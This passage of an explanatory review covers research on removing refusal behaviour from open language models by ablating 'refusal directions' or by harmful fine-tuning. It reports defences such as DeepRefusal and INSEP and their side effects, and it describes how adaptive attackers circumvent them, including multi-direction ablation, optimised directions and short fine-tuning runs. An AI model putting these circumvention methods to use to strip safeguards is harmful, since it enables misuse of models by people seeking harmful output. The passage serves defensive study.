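| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 72% | 96% |

With 50 prompts, the standard error can reach 7 points, and the researchers counted refusals by keyword. DeepRefusal's losses are too large and consistent for either sampling error or keyword counting to explain them all. Coalson and Hong's own method did better on four of the five models, but Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B still lost about 25 points each.

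The other side effects were smaller. In the original study, DeepRefusal lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 75.4 to 72.4 and barely changed its MMLU score. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell from 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of that drop, since it alone lowered the score to 6.3. ReFAT reportedly lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points and XSTest compliance by at most 4 points.

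### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can choose an attack to get around it. Recomputing the refusal direction on the retrained model is a first step, and it was enough to expose the weakness in Llama 2 7B. Extended refusals were tested against a search over many candidate directions, but only one direction was ablated at a time.

*INSEP* tested four ablation methods, some of which remove several directions, and let the attacker choose the layer. The attacker's prompts came largely from the same collections as the training prompts, although the researchers also tried separate ones. They did not test an attacker who optimises a direction against the defended model. This gap is important because such an attacker does not need a difference in means, and Wollschläger and colleagues had already found optimised directions that worked well on ordinary models.

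An attacker can also remove refusal by fine-tuning the model instead of ablating it. On Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the *INSEP* defence had a harm score of 0.15 under the most effective ablation, compared with 0.83 for the undefended model. But the defence made almost no difference after a short run of harmful fine-tuning, when the scores were 0.72 and 0.73.

Across released models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that resistance to refusal removal has not risen uniformly from one generation to the next.

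One released model resists single-direction ablation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. Ablating the direction from the end of the prompt turned only 4 percent of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating the direction from the last reasoning token turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The paper concludes that refusal is distributed in this model. That may be right, but these three failures don't rule out that some other single direction would work.
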